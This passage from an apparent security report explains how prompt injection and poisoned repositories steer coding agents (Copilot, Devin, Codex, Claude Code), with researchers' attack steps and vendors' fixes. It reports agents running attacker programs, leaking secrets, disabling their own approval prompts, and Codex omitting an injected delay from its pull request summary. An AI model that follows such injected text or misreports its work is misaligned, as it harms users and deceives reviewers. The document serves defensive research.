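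People can also give Codex tasks by mentioning it in a pull request comment. Codex can then push a fix to the pull request's branch if it has permission, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. A user in the OpenAI forum post *Agent unable to write to GitHub* quotes the connector's permissions as read and write access to code, issues, pull requests, actions and workflows. The user's quote is weaker evidence than an official list, but it suggests that Codex's narrow defaults come more from how OpenAI runs the agent than from limited GitHub permissions.

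### On the developer's own computer

A coding agent on a programmer's computer runs under the programmer's account. Without a sandbox, it can use whatever that account can use, which may include other projects, saved passwords and a company's internal network.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control for local Codex. A sandbox enforced by the operating system determines what commands can do, and an approval policy determines when Codex must ask for permission. By default, commands can't use the network, and Codex can write only in the current workspace. It asks before going beyond these limits. Even within the workspace, it can't change the folders that contain Git's records or Codex's own configuration, so an injected instruction can't simply rewrite the agent's settings.

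Users can turn off Codex's sandbox and approval prompts together, which OpenAI advises against. Some people do this inside a container for safety, but OpenAI warns that a malicious project could still steal anything in that container, including the user's Codex credentials.

Other products have different local defaults. Copilot's command-line version asks for permission before acting and confines its actions to the current folder, but its local sandbox is off by default. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, software decides whether to allow an action instead of asking the user each time.

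Anthropic had evidence that people are bad at answering those prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. Reviewing a finished pull request is a different task from answering frequent prompts, so the study doesn't show that reviewers would miss as much.

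A limit on one tool may also not apply to another. When PromptArmor tested Google's Antigravity in 2025, Antigravity's file reader refused to open a credentials file, but the model read the same file through the command line. An operating-system sandbox can avoid this problem because it applies to every command, whichever tool the model uses.

### Defaults compared

The table shows the default settings in GitHub's, Cognition's and OpenAI's documentation as of November 2026. Vendors change these defaults often, and an organization may have changed its own settings.

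| | Copilot cloud agent | Devin in the cloud | Codex in the cloud | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | People with write access | Members of the Devin organization; a pull request comment also requires write access | Codex users, including through pull request comments | The person using the computer |
| Repositories | The one where it runs | All or selected, chosen when connecting GitHub | The one chosen for the task | Usually the current workspace |
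| Where it can write | One branch | Branches, pull requests, workflow files and new repositories | Its container; also a pull request's branch, if asked and permitted | The current workspace, except protected folders |
| Secrets | Agents secrets only | The organization's, plus any for the user, repository, session or Bot | None once the agent starts | Depends on what the sandbox exposes |
| Internet | Allowlist of GitHub and common software sources | No restriction unless a profile sets one | Off | Off for commands; web search uses stored results |
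| Human approval | Needed for workflows and merging | Depends on the project's branch rules; optional for secrets | A person opens the pull request after seeing the diff | Needed to write outside the workspace or use the network |
| Main changes available | Turn off the firewall or workflow approval; let outsiders trigger automations | Add a profile that restricts the network, GitHub access or tools | Allow some or all internet addresses | Remove the sandbox and approval prompts |

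## What happened when researchers hid instructions in tasks given to Copilot and Devin?

In 2025, security researchers got Copilot's cloud agent and Devin to carry out instructions that an outsider had hidden in an ordinary-looking task. The attacks on Copilot relied on gaps in GitHub's controls, and one of them also needed a maintainer to merge the result. Devin had few controls beyond the model's judgement, so an attacker who could mislead the model could take over Devin's machine and collect its secrets. GitHub closed the main gaps within about two months. Cognition acknowledged the report on Devin but stopped answering the researcher. It has since added restrictions that customers have to turn on.

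### An issue that changed after the maintainer approved it

On 21 May 2025, two days after the Copilot agent's public preview began, the security researcher Adnan Khan reported that an outsider could use the agent to steal a repository's secrets. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Khan describes an attack in which the maintainer did nothing unusual. The attacker opened a reasonable feature request on a public project, and the maintainer read it and assigned it to Copilot.

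Copilot read the issue a few seconds after being assigned to it. The author of an issue can edit it at any time, so the attacker could replace the text during that gap, and Copilot would work from the new version. The attacker could then restore the original text and delete the record of the edit. On the recipe site, the maintainer would have approved a request for a Spanish menu and seen only that request whenever she looked at the page, while Copilot worked from a version that asked for more.

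Khan's test issue was a request for a page about human-friendly software development. The altered version also included a request for a new CI workflow, and Copilot added one to its branch.

The workflow was dangerous because Copilot had put it on a branch in the project's own repository, so GitHub ran it with access to secrets and a token that could write. People without write access normally propose changes from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository, and workflows that run in a fork's context get a read-only token and no secrets.

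GitHub required approval only for workflow runs that Copilot triggered, so the attacker could open a pull request against Copilot's new branch and the workflow would start without approval. According to Khan, this gave the attacker all the secrets available to the repository and a token with full write access.

GitHub already had stricter limits for Dependabot, its service that updates the outside libraries a project uses. Dependabot's pull requests also bring in code from elsewhere, so the workflows they trigger get a read-only token that can't approve pull requests, and they use a separate set of secrets. For Copilot, GitHub relied on manual approval alone. If it had applied Dependabot's limits to every workflow on Copilot's branches, the injected workflow could have stolen much less, whoever started it.

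GitHub closed the route in stages:

- On 22 or 23 May 2025 (Khan gives both dates), it stopped pull requests aimed at Copilot's branches from triggering this kind of workflow.
- In July 2025, it fixed the gap between assignment and reading. On 31 July, it paid Khan a bounty for the report, which had a severity rating of "high".
- On 8 December 2025, it changed the trigger for all projects, so that only the version of a workflow on the default branch can run. A workflow that exists only on an agent's branch no longer qualifies.

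Khan had sent GitHub a second report on 22 May 2025, about another route to the same general behaviour. In October, GitHub told him that it would check with its engineers. The flaw still worked when he tested it again on 2 December. In July 2026, his account still listed it as something he couldn't disclose, so it is unclear whether GitHub has fixed it. Khan also wrote that Copilot users are no longer at risk from attackers who change an issue and run workflows without approval, but this is convincing only for the first route.

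### The same gap in other bots

François Proulx of the security firm BoostSecurity independently found Copilot's timing gap. He reported it on 3 June 2025, and GitHub marked his report as a duplicate the next day. On 10 November, GitHub confirmed to him that it had fixed the problem. BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* puts the gap at about three seconds and says it existed because Copilot didn't check that the last edit to the issue came before the assignment.

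Proulx had already found this flaw in a bot without a language model. At NVIDIA, maintainers could approve an outsider's code for testing with a short comment, and a bot would then copy the code into the main repository. The outsider could change the code after the comment but before the bot copied it. NVIDIA fixed this by making maintainers name the exact commit they were approving, which nobody can alter afterwards.

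An issue normally has no such identifier, so a product has to save a copy of the text when the issue is assigned or compare the times of the edit and the assignment. Comparing times is easy to get wrong. Proulx found that the Jupyter Notebook project had added such a check to one of its workflows, but the check looked for a timestamp in the wrong place, found nothing and let the job continue.

### A backdoor in Copilot's pull request

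Khan's attack targeted secrets. Trail of Bits, another security firm, tested whether an outsider could get harmful code into the software itself. Its *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, published in August 2025, describes an attack on a small web application that the firm built for the test. As on the recipe site, the issue was a request for more languages, here Spanish and French. It also contained hidden text, so a maintainer looking at the page would have seen only the polite request.

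Copilot added the languages and opened a pull request that looked normal but contained a backdoor in a long machine-generated file that reviewers seldom read line by line. Once the maintainer merged and deployed the change, the attacker could run commands on the application's server.

Two of GitHub's protections were active, but neither stopped the attack. The filter removed some kinds of hidden text from the issue but missed the kind Trail of Bits used. The firewall let the agent download files from GitHub's own addresses, where anyone can publish, so the attacker didn't need an outside server. Text markers also separated the issue from the rest of Copilot's input, but the model couldn't reliably tell the real markers from imitations inside the issue.

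The maintainer still had to assign the issue and merge the pull request, so a careful reviewer could have stopped the attack. Trail of Bits made the issue and the pull request public and invited readers to check whether they would have caught it, but it didn't measure how many did. The firm played both attacker and maintainer, so the test shows that the backdoor could reach the pull request but gives much weaker evidence about whether a real project would have merged it.

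Trail of Bits' account doesn't include a response from GitHub or a date for a fix. GitHub's automatic checks on the agent's code might catch some backdoors, but a database of known vulnerabilities is unlikely to include a package that an attacker made for a single target.

### RoguePilot in GitHub Codespaces

Copilot also works inside GitHub Codespaces, which gives programmers a ready-made development environment in the cloud. When a programmer opens a codespace from an issue, Copilot immediately receives the issue's description as a prompt. Orca Security, a cloud security firm, used this feature in an attack it called RoguePilot. The programmer only had to open a codespace from the attacker's issue.

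Orca hid its instructions in HTML comments in a GitHub issue, and the comments reached Copilot's model in Codespaces. Trail of Bits found that GitHub removes such comments before Copilot's cloud agent sees an issue, so the cloud agent had a protection that Copilot in Codespaces lacked.

The instructions led Copilot to open a pull request that the attacker had prepared, which gave it a path to a file outside the project folder containing the codespace's token. Copilot was supposed to stay inside that folder, but it checked only where the path began. An editor feature that automatically fetches certain web addresses then sent the token to Orca's server. The token gave read and write access to the repository, so whoever received it could take over the project.

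*RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces* (The Hacker News, February 2026) reported that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had patched the flaw. Orca says GitHub responded promptly and worked with it on the fix. However, *RCE in VSCode Copilot Chat* (ahacker1, May 2026) described another attack that began with the same button and bypassed a confirmation step meant to protect sensitive files.

### Taking over Devin's machine

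Johann Rehberger, who publishes his security research as Embrace the Red, paid $500 for 30 days of access to Devin and tested it in April 2025. He described the results in three posts, published on 6, 7 and 8 August according to Willison's *The Summer of Johann*.

Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes a test in which Rehberger controlled a GitHub issue and a website. The issue mentioned a support tool that would supposedly help with debugging. The user only had to ask Devin to look into the issue.

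Devin followed the link to Rehberger's website and downloaded a program. The program didn't run at first because the file lacked execute permission, so Devin changed the permission and tried again. The program then connected to Rehberger's server and gave him remote control of the machine. The attack succeeded because Devin worked around the error, which is a large part of what makes coding agents useful.

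In some early attempts, Devin cancelled the program fairly quickly. This offered little protection, because a program can copy secrets off a machine within milliseconds. Rehberger also carried out a similar attack on a Devin session that a user had started from Slack and that nobody was watching.

Rehberger led Devin to a website because this was more reliable, but he notes that Devin also followed complicated instructions placed directly in an issue. Devin's browser, command line and internet connection all worked as Cognition had designed them, so the attack didn't depend on a software bug in the usual sense.

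### How secrets could leave Devin

In Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, Rehberger tried several ways of getting a customer's stored secrets out of Devin. Most worked without any action from the user after the initial task.

| Route | Result in 2025 | Closest control in Cognition's 2026 documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | Devin sent its environment variables to an outside server, after correcting several of its own errors | Optional allowlist of network addresses |
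| Browser | Devin visited a web address that contained the secrets; in another test, it pasted Jira and Slack tokens into an outside website | The same optional allowlist |
| Images in the chat | The chat page requested an image from an outside server, and the request contained the secrets | Optional setting that loads outside images only after a click |
| Links in Slack | Nothing leaked automatically, but clicking the link sent the secret | Cognition had apparently turned off automatic link previews before the test |
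| Public web address for a local program | Devin made the files on its machine available to anyone with the address | Optional network allowlist, which Cognition describes only as a limit on outbound connections |

A firewall around the agent's machine isn't always enough to prevent leaks. In the image route, the user's browser loads the images in the chat, so the request goes out from the user's computer. Slack's link previews could have caused a similar leak, but Rehberger credits Cognition with apparently disabling them.

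The last route used a tool that makes a program on Devin's machine reachable from the public internet. Cognition built it so that people could try out a website while Devin was still working on it. Embrace the Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* quotes an instruction in the tool's description for Devin to make sure that the programs it exposed couldn't access anything else running locally. Rehberger found no technical limit that enforced this instruction and no step where a person had to approve exposing a program.

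Devin at first refused to publish its files, but it complied after Rehberger rearranged the request to make its purpose less obvious. It started a program that shared the files, gave the program a public address and leaked that address through an image in the chat. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), the slides for a December 2025 talk, reports that Devin often refused the direct version and that the rearranged version worked consistently, but gives no count of attempts for either. The refusals show that the model had some resistance to injection, but no other safeguard stopped the attack once that failed.

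### Cognition's response

Rehberger reported all of this to Cognition on 6 April 2025. Cognition had a page inviting such reports by email, and it acknowledged his within a few days. It then didn't answer his questions about fixes and publication for more than 120 days, so he published his findings.

His advice to Cognition included blocking outbound connections by default and not loading images or links from untrusted sites in the chat. He also recommended that a person approve sensitive actions through a separate mechanism that the model can't influence. A confirmation in the chat isn't enough, because an attacker who controls the model also controls what it writes there.

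Cognition doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the findings. Rehberger's December slides give fix dates for flaws he found in Claude Code, Amazon Q and the version of Copilot in Microsoft's code editor, but none for Devin. Anthropic fixed a data leak in Claude Code 11 days after he reported it.

Cognition has since changed Devin in ways that match some of Rehberger's advice. Cognition's *Recent Updates* (2026) records that security profiles, which can restrict a session's network access, became generally available on 7 August 2026, about a year after his posts. Since July 2026, Devin has also been able to ask a user for access to a blocked address. This is close to the separate approval he wanted, because the network stays closed until the user agrees, regardless of what the model writes.

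In November 2026, Cognition (2026) added the setting that blocks external images until someone clicks on them. It also let customers require approval for individual tools that Devin reaches through the Model Context Protocol. None of these announcements mentions Rehberger, so it isn't clear whether his report prompted the changes.

These controls differ from his advice mainly in that they are optional, and a session with no profile runs unrestricted. A customer who never opens the security settings may therefore still have a Devin that can contact any address on the internet, as it could in April 2025.

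Enterprise customers can also turn on a filter for prompt injection. Cognition's *AI Guardrails* says the filter screens users' messages and pull request comments before Devin processes them, and can log or block a message, warn the user, or end the session. Cognition doesn't list websites, issues or repository files among the things the filter screens. Rehberger's instructions were on websites and in issues that Devin opened, so the filter might not have screened them.

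### How the two designs differed

To steal secrets through Copilot's cloud agent, Khan had to combine three weaknesses: the timing gap, a model that followed the altered issue, and a workflow rule that overlooked outsiders. GitHub broke the attack within two days by fixing the workflow rule, even though the other two weaknesses remained. With Devin, Rehberger only needed the model to follow his instructions, because the secrets were already on the machine and the machine could reach his server.

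A maintainer could still stop Trail of Bits' attack on Copilot by reviewing the pull request, because the backdoor did nothing until it was merged. Devin's users had no such chance, because the agent had already sent out the secrets before there was a pull request to review. The difference comes from the attackers' goals as well as the products' designs, since reviewing a diff can keep bad code out of a project but can't recover a stolen password.

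GitHub also has an advantage over its competitors because it runs both the agent and the platform. Khan points out that GitHub doesn't run workflows from its own agent until a person approves them, but doesn't let other companies opt their apps into the same check. Devin would benefit from a similar rule, since its GitHub connection includes permission to write workflow files. Khan considers GitHub's policy unfair to competitors, and it also leaves their customers less safe.

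These results don't allow a fair comparison of the two products, because nobody ran the same attack on both and the researchers had different goals. They also don't show that cloud agents are a worse choice than local ones. Rehberger recommends cloud agents because they are better isolated, according to heise online's *39C3*, a report on his December talk.

### What a single demonstration can show

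Each of these attacks worked on a particular version of a product, which is enough to refute a claim that a filter or firewall makes the attack impossible. How often the attacks would work can't be estimated, because none of the researchers published a success rate. They also kept adjusting their instructions until the agent complied, as Rehberger did after Devin's refusals, and researchers seldom write up the products they failed to break.

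Even a low success rate could matter, though, because opening an issue costs almost nothing. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an injected issue works 1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

For 100 attempts, this is about 63%. An attacker can't repeat the attempt at will, because a maintainer has to assign each issue to an agent and would probably notice if a project received many strange ones. But the attacker could spread the issues over many projects.

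The demonstrations also don't show how the products behave now. GitHub has fixed the flaws that Khan and Orca described, and both vendors use newer models. Newer models may be better at recognizing an injection, but they can also be better at reading hidden instructions. Rehberger hid instructions in an issue for Google's Jules using characters that people can't see. He found that Gemini 2.5 was very good at interpreting such characters and that its successor, Gemini 3, was even better. A change of model therefore doesn't guarantee that a 2025 attack has stopped working, and someone has to test it again to find out.

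The fixes to the surrounding software are more dependable, because if GitHub blocks a workflow from starting, it won't run however persuasive the injected text is. According to heise online, Rehberger told his audience that an attacker couldn't get around the vendors' fixes for his findings by slightly rewording the instructions.

### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

According to Khan, GitHub's position is that prompt injection alone isn't a vulnerability. GitHub warns customers about the risk and documents the few kinds of text that Copilot ignores. Khan largely agrees. He calls injection a weakness and thinks whoever gives an agent a task is responsible for checking the task's contents.

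One practical argument for this view is that security teams use the word "vulnerability" for a defect that a vendor can fix, and no vendor knows how to make a model ignore every malicious instruction while still following useful ones. If GitHub accepted each successful injection as a separate vulnerability, it would keep receiving reports that differed only in wording. Asking researchers to show which control failed leads to fixes like the one for Khan's workflow. GitHub still treated Khan's report as a serious vulnerability and paid for it.

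Khan objects, about his own attack, that the person often can't do the checking. He distinguishes text that most people wouldn't check from text that nobody could check. Because of the timing gap, nobody could check the malicious version, which didn't exist when the maintainer approved the issue. Hidden text is a less extreme case. A maintainer could find it in the issue's raw source, but GitHub's page doesn't show it to her or give her a reason to look there, and the agent still receives it.

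Other researchers put more of the responsibility on vendors. Orca argues that vendors should treat text from issues and pull requests as untrusted and not pass it to an agent automatically. The paper version of Rehberger's talk, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), criticizes the industry for treating insecure designs as normal while shifting responsibility to users.

In 2025, the security company Tenable found that Copilot Chat could be made to follow instructions in a file's name. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor planned no fix. The vendor thought the problem should be handled by Workspace Trust, a feature of Microsoft's code editor that asks users whether they trust a project's folder. But people may trust a folder because they want to work on its code, without expecting its file names to direct their assistant.

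GitHub's position is most reasonable when the person sees exactly the text the model will receive and has time to read it. Even then, Khan expects developers to tire of approving Copilot's workflows and to write software that approves them automatically. The maintainer's first reading of the issue would then be the only human check.

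## Can a project's own files mislead the agent?

A project's own files can mislead a coding agent in three ways. An attacker can put an instruction in a README or another document, and the agent may follow it after opening the file. An attacker can also put the instruction in AGENTS.md or another file that the product loads automatically. Finally, the attack can be ordinary code, such as a test or an install script, that does damage when the agent runs it.

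A project's code can do harm even when the agent follows its user's instructions. Suppose someone asks an agent to run the recipe site's tests, and one of the tests sends saved passwords to a stranger's server. A person who ran the same tests would have lost the same passwords. Better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't use an injected prompt.

An attacker can get such files in front of an agent by publishing a project, taking over a maintainer's account, or persuading a maintainer to merge a small change. The victims are often visitors to the project rather than its maintainers. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that an attack in a README harms visitors, because maintainers write the file and visitors' agents read it.

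### Instructions in a README

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) added harmful instructions to 500 real READMEs from GitHub projects in several programming languages. Each instruction presented sending a private file elsewhere as a step in installing the software. They tested Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, with access to a terminal, files and the network. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server.

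The success rate was as high as 85% and changed little with the programming language or the instruction's position in the file. In small tests of seven runs each, the agent uploaded the file in six runs but emailed it in only one. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email as risky without applying the same caution to uploads.

These numbers come from one agent running a model that is now old. In a separate simulation, Gemini, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to use a data-leaking function in 46% to 79% of runs. That range isn't comparable with the 85%, because the simulation measured only attempts. The researchers couldn't run systematic tests on Copilot or Cursor.

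Kao and colleagues did test OpenDevin, an open-source agent separate from Cognition's Devin. It found the private file and tried to send it, but its sandbox blocked outbound traffic. They attribute the failure to limited capability rather than to security, since the model had already complied. But blocking outbound traffic is a security control, and here it kept the file from leaving the sandbox.

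Fifteen participants from a European university each reviewed three of the altered READMEs, and none identified the planted instructions as suspicious. The researchers had asked them to improve the documents' clarity, so the result is better evidence about ordinary reading than about a security review. The researchers also tried 12 rule-based scanners and six detectors based on language models, but none reliably caught the instructions without flagging too many harmless files.

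Some evidence suggests that newer models have the same weakness. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a July 2026 demonstration in which README text and supporting files got Claude Code and Codex to run a harmful program during a security review. The attack worked on models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in modes where software approves most actions. The institute gives no success rate, so the result can't show whether these models are harder to mislead than Sonnet 3.7.

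### Instructions that load automatically

In the best-known experiment on instruction files, *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted 314 different instructions in rule files taken from a popular public collection. The instructions covered 70 techniques, such as searching for passwords or creating new user accounts, from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers set two code editors, Cursor and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code with Copilot, to run commands without asking for approval, then asked them to improve a project according to the rules.

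When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project, the success rate in Copilot was 52.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while in Cursor it was 69.1% with Claude and about three-quarters with Gemini. Gemini was safer than Claude in Copilot but riskier in Cursor, so a model's rate in one product is a poor guide to its rate in another.

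Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the editor ran a command that matched the planted instruction, even if the command didn't finish. A manual check showed that the editor had carried out the whole action in about 90% of the successes. The researchers ran each test only once.

The wording of the planted instruction mattered a lot. In a follow-up with 20 attacks on Cursor, changing the user's request made little difference, but one weaker framing of the instruction worked in none of the 20 and another worked in one. The 84% therefore partly reflects how well one template worked on the editors of mid-2025, and isn't an estimate of how often a typical malicious file would work, then or now.

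In another 314 tests, the planted instruction asked for harmful code in the program instead of a direct command. The editor wrote code with the harmful pattern in 88% of them. Blocking the agent's terminal wouldn't have been enough to prevent harm, because a developer who later ran the program would have triggered that code.

Later tests of other agents found lower attack success rates, though they used different attacks. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that standard prompt injections succeeded in 23.3% of tests on Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code also scored 36.7% on its ordinary tasks during these attacks, compared with 70% for Codex, so some of its apparent resistance may come from getting less done.

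*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested an attack using instruction files that presented the removal of defensive checks as good engineering, without asking for a vulnerability or mentioning security. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode, running two Chinese models, completed 36 programming tasks with and without the files. The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction.

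This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Mohammadi and colleagues that agents always followed a written standard requiring the worse form. One possible reason is that those standards settled a single, clearly defined choice, whereas a secure solution here required the agent to notice which check the code needed. This experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect, since a difference of fewer than six tasks could be due to chance.

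The agents differed more in what they told the user. Claude Code named the instruction file in about two-thirds of its final messages, and once said it had left out checks because of the file's instructions. OpenCode rarely mentioned the file outside its reasoning, which a user may never read. In 18 sessions the reasoning described the file as an attack, but the final message named the file in only four of them. Recognizing the attack didn't reliably protect the code. In one session the model decided to disregard the file but still wrote an insecure solution, although the same agent had written a secure one without the file.

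### Why an agent must not edit its own limits

A misleading file is more dangerous if the agent can change its own permissions. In 2025, Copilot in Visual Studio Code could write to files in the open project without asking. One of those files held the project's editor settings, including an experimental option that turned off Copilot's approval prompts. An injected instruction could therefore make Copilot turn on that option and then run commands on the developer's computer without approval.

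Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025 and described it on Embrace the Red. At least two other researchers had found it independently. Microsoft was already tracking the problem and fixed it that August. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 and lists versions of Visual Studio 2022, a related Microsoft product, as affected.

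The approval prompts failed because the agent could turn them off. If an agent can change its own settings without approval, it also has every permission those new settings allow. Copilot could write project files without approval, and one of those files controlled its approval settings, so it could give itself permission to run any command the developer could run.

The same reasoning applies to any file that another program treats as configuration. Rehberger found that Copilot could also write files that define automatic tasks or connect the editor to outside services. Developers often use several agents on one project, so one agent might loosen another's restrictions. Rehberger would prefer that a person approve every file change. That would help, but people who see many prompts tend to approve them, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed. Making a few configuration files read-only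 for the agent interrupts the user less, and Codex already does this with its own settings folder on a developer's computer.

An instruction file can redirect the agent that reads it, even though it doesn't grant permissions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of Codex in the cloud, with the agent's internet access off. NVIDIA's security researchers made a software library that wrote a malicious AGENTS.md when it ran inside Codex, then asked Codex to change a greeting in a small program that used the library.

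Codex found the new file and followed its instructions. It added a five-minute delay to the program, left the greeting as it was, and didn't mention the delay in the pull request summary. Turning off internet access couldn't prevent a change to the code.

In August 2025, OpenAI told NVIDIA that the attack added little to the risk of using a malicious library and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since such a library can already run its own code. The incident still shows why a reviewer shouldn't rely on an agent's summary, since the delay was visible in the diff. The malicious AGENTS.md was also a new file that nobody had committed, so a check for unexpected changes to instruction files could have caught it.

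### When the project's tests do the harm

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents run harmful code already in a project. Its benchmark, CIPR (Coding in Poisoned Repos), uses 20 real repositories, including the web framework React and the Requests library, with five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The researchers planted code that read a file on the agent's machine and sent its contents to a test server.

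They varied three things that a user controls:

- The task was to set up the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug or add a requested feature.
- The request was either plain or in one of three styles based on prompts that people had posted on social media, such as very terse or full of typing errors.
- The agent had no extra guidance, ordinary skills, or ordinary skills plus security rules.

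This gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations. The researchers ran each one on all 20 repositories with two versions of the planted code, for a total of 1,920 runs. Codex with GPT-5.4 ran in isolated containers, with no person approving its actions. An attack succeeded if the file's contents reached the server. The researchers used a language model to determine from each session's record whether the agent had warned about the planted code, and the model's overall count matched a human check of 192 sessions.

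| Task | File the researchers altered | Attack succeeded | Agent gave a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | Build configuration | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the difference between tasks as up to 4.5-fold, but 45.5 ÷ 8.6 is about 5.3. Either way, running the tests was by far the riskiest task.

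Part of the explanation is that an agent that has to make the whole test suite pass will probably run the altered test, whereas an agent fixing one bug may run only a few tests. The researchers altered a test file for all three tasks other than setup, so those three rates are reasonably comparable.

The gap between setup and testing is harder to interpret because both the task and the altered file changed. In runs with no skills or rules, the agent read the altered file in 86% of setup runs and 72% of test runs, so it didn't simply overlook the build configuration. Zhu and colleagues think agents treat build files as something to check and tests as something to run. In one example from the axios library, Codex noticed a suspicious step in the build configuration and warned the user before installing anything. When asked to run the tests, it read the altered test file and kept fixing and rerunning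 the suite. This explanation is plausible, but the planted code may also have looked more out of place in a build file. Putting the same code in the same file for both tasks would separate the two explanations.

Security rules made warnings more common but did not clearly prevent attacks. With ordinary skills, Codex gave a warning in 10.1% of runs and the attack succeeded in 25.5%. With the security rules added, warnings rose to 14.8% and the success rate was 22.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. Without skills or rules, the success rate was 22.6%. Zhu and colleagues say that warnings often came after the harmful code had started running. For warnings to prevent attacks, a product would need to stop the session when the model gives one, and the warning would have to come before the code runs.

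Terse requests lowered the attack's success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, a statistically significant difference after accounting for the task and the skills. But Codex also completed fewer of its tasks when the request was terse, so writing shorter prompts is a weak defence. In one example, it ran two test commands instead of six and never reached the planted code.

The researchers also compared agents without extra skills or rules. The success rate was 23.0% for Codex with GPT-5.5, 7.7% for OpenCode with GPT-5.4 and 6.6% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Running the tests was the riskiest task for all three. OpenCode used the same model as Codex in the main experiment, so the large gap between them must come from other parts of the product or from how it ran in the test.

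The low rate for Claude Code needs particular caution because the paper records it as completing none of its tasks in these runs, and an agent that stops early can avoid harmful code by accident. The task-completion figures may also be wrong, since the paper gives both 64% and 37% for what appear to be the same Codex runs. Attack success is a more reliable measure because it depended on data arriving at a server.

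CIPR covers only data theft, and only agents that can act without approval. It also doesn't compare agents with people. Many programmers run a new project's tests without reading them first, so the 45.5% doesn't show that an agent is more careless than a person.

### Setup steps that fetch something else

Reading every file in advance may not reveal what a project will do, because a script can download its harmful part later. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this with Claude Code on a developer's computer. They work on 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI products.

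The user asked Claude Code only to get a newly copied project running. Claude Code installed the required packages and tried to start the program, which stopped with an error because a setup step was missing. The error message and the project's instructions both named the step, and Claude Code ran it. The step started a script that fetched text from the internet and executed it as a command, which gave the researchers control of the computer with all the developer's permissions.

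The harmful command was stored outside the repository, so a scanner could examine every file and find only a script that looked up a configuration value. The attacker could also change the command later without making a commit, so a project that was safe when scanned might become harmful afterward. The documentation included an ordinary instruction to run the setup step, which the agent had good reason to follow, and the harm came from what the script did next.

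Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including any scripts and anything those scripts download. This would be more useful than showing the command alone, but the user would still have to read it. The product would also need to run exactly the text it had shown, or the attacker could change the text after it was shown, as Khan did with his GitHub issue. Hall and Engelbrecht describe a single demonstration and don't estimate how often the attack would work.

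An error message helped lead Claude Code to the harmful step. *CARI* (2026) tested attacks through text that reaches agents while a program is running. The attacks worked in 61.3% of runs on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The same models were easier to attack in a simple research agent, at 84.7% and 98.0%, so the commercial products do add some protection. Some attacks still worked every time on both products, including one that collected the machine's network address, while others never worked. The blocked attacks tended to mention obviously sensitive files or commands, so the products may have reacted to the wording more than to the action.

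Setup instructions can also send an agent to the wrong package. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) altered the READMEs, dependency lists and build files of small Python projects. They asked Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Copilot's command-line version to install everything the projects needed. Across nine combinations of product and model, the agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings of a package's name but almost always missed packages from an untrusted source. An agent can't treat every unusual source as an attack, because some projects have good reasons to use one.

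The same model could behave differently in two products. In one test of an untrusted source, it caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs through the first product and 9 of 30 through the second. With a different untrusted source, it caught the problem in 0 of 10 runs through the first and 10 of 10 through the second. A buyer therefore can't judge an agent's safety from the model's name or from a single test of the product.

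Adding a security prompt helped only with the kind of problem it named. A program that checked each package's name, source and version before installation closed most of the gap. This check doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack, but it covers only packages, so it probably wouldn't have stopped Hall and Engelbrecht's attack, where the harmful step was a script in the project itself.

### How far the results apply to cloud agents

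Of these tests, only NVIDIA's used a vendor's unattended cloud service. Zhu and colleagues ran command-line agents unattended in containers, which is similar but lacks the vendors' own network and secret controls. The attacks by Liu and colleagues, Hall and Engelbrecht, and Bagmar and Saraf concern agents on a developer's own computer, as do Rehberger's attack on Copilot's settings and the AI Now Institute's demonstration. Kao and colleagues used a desktop agent with similarly broad access.

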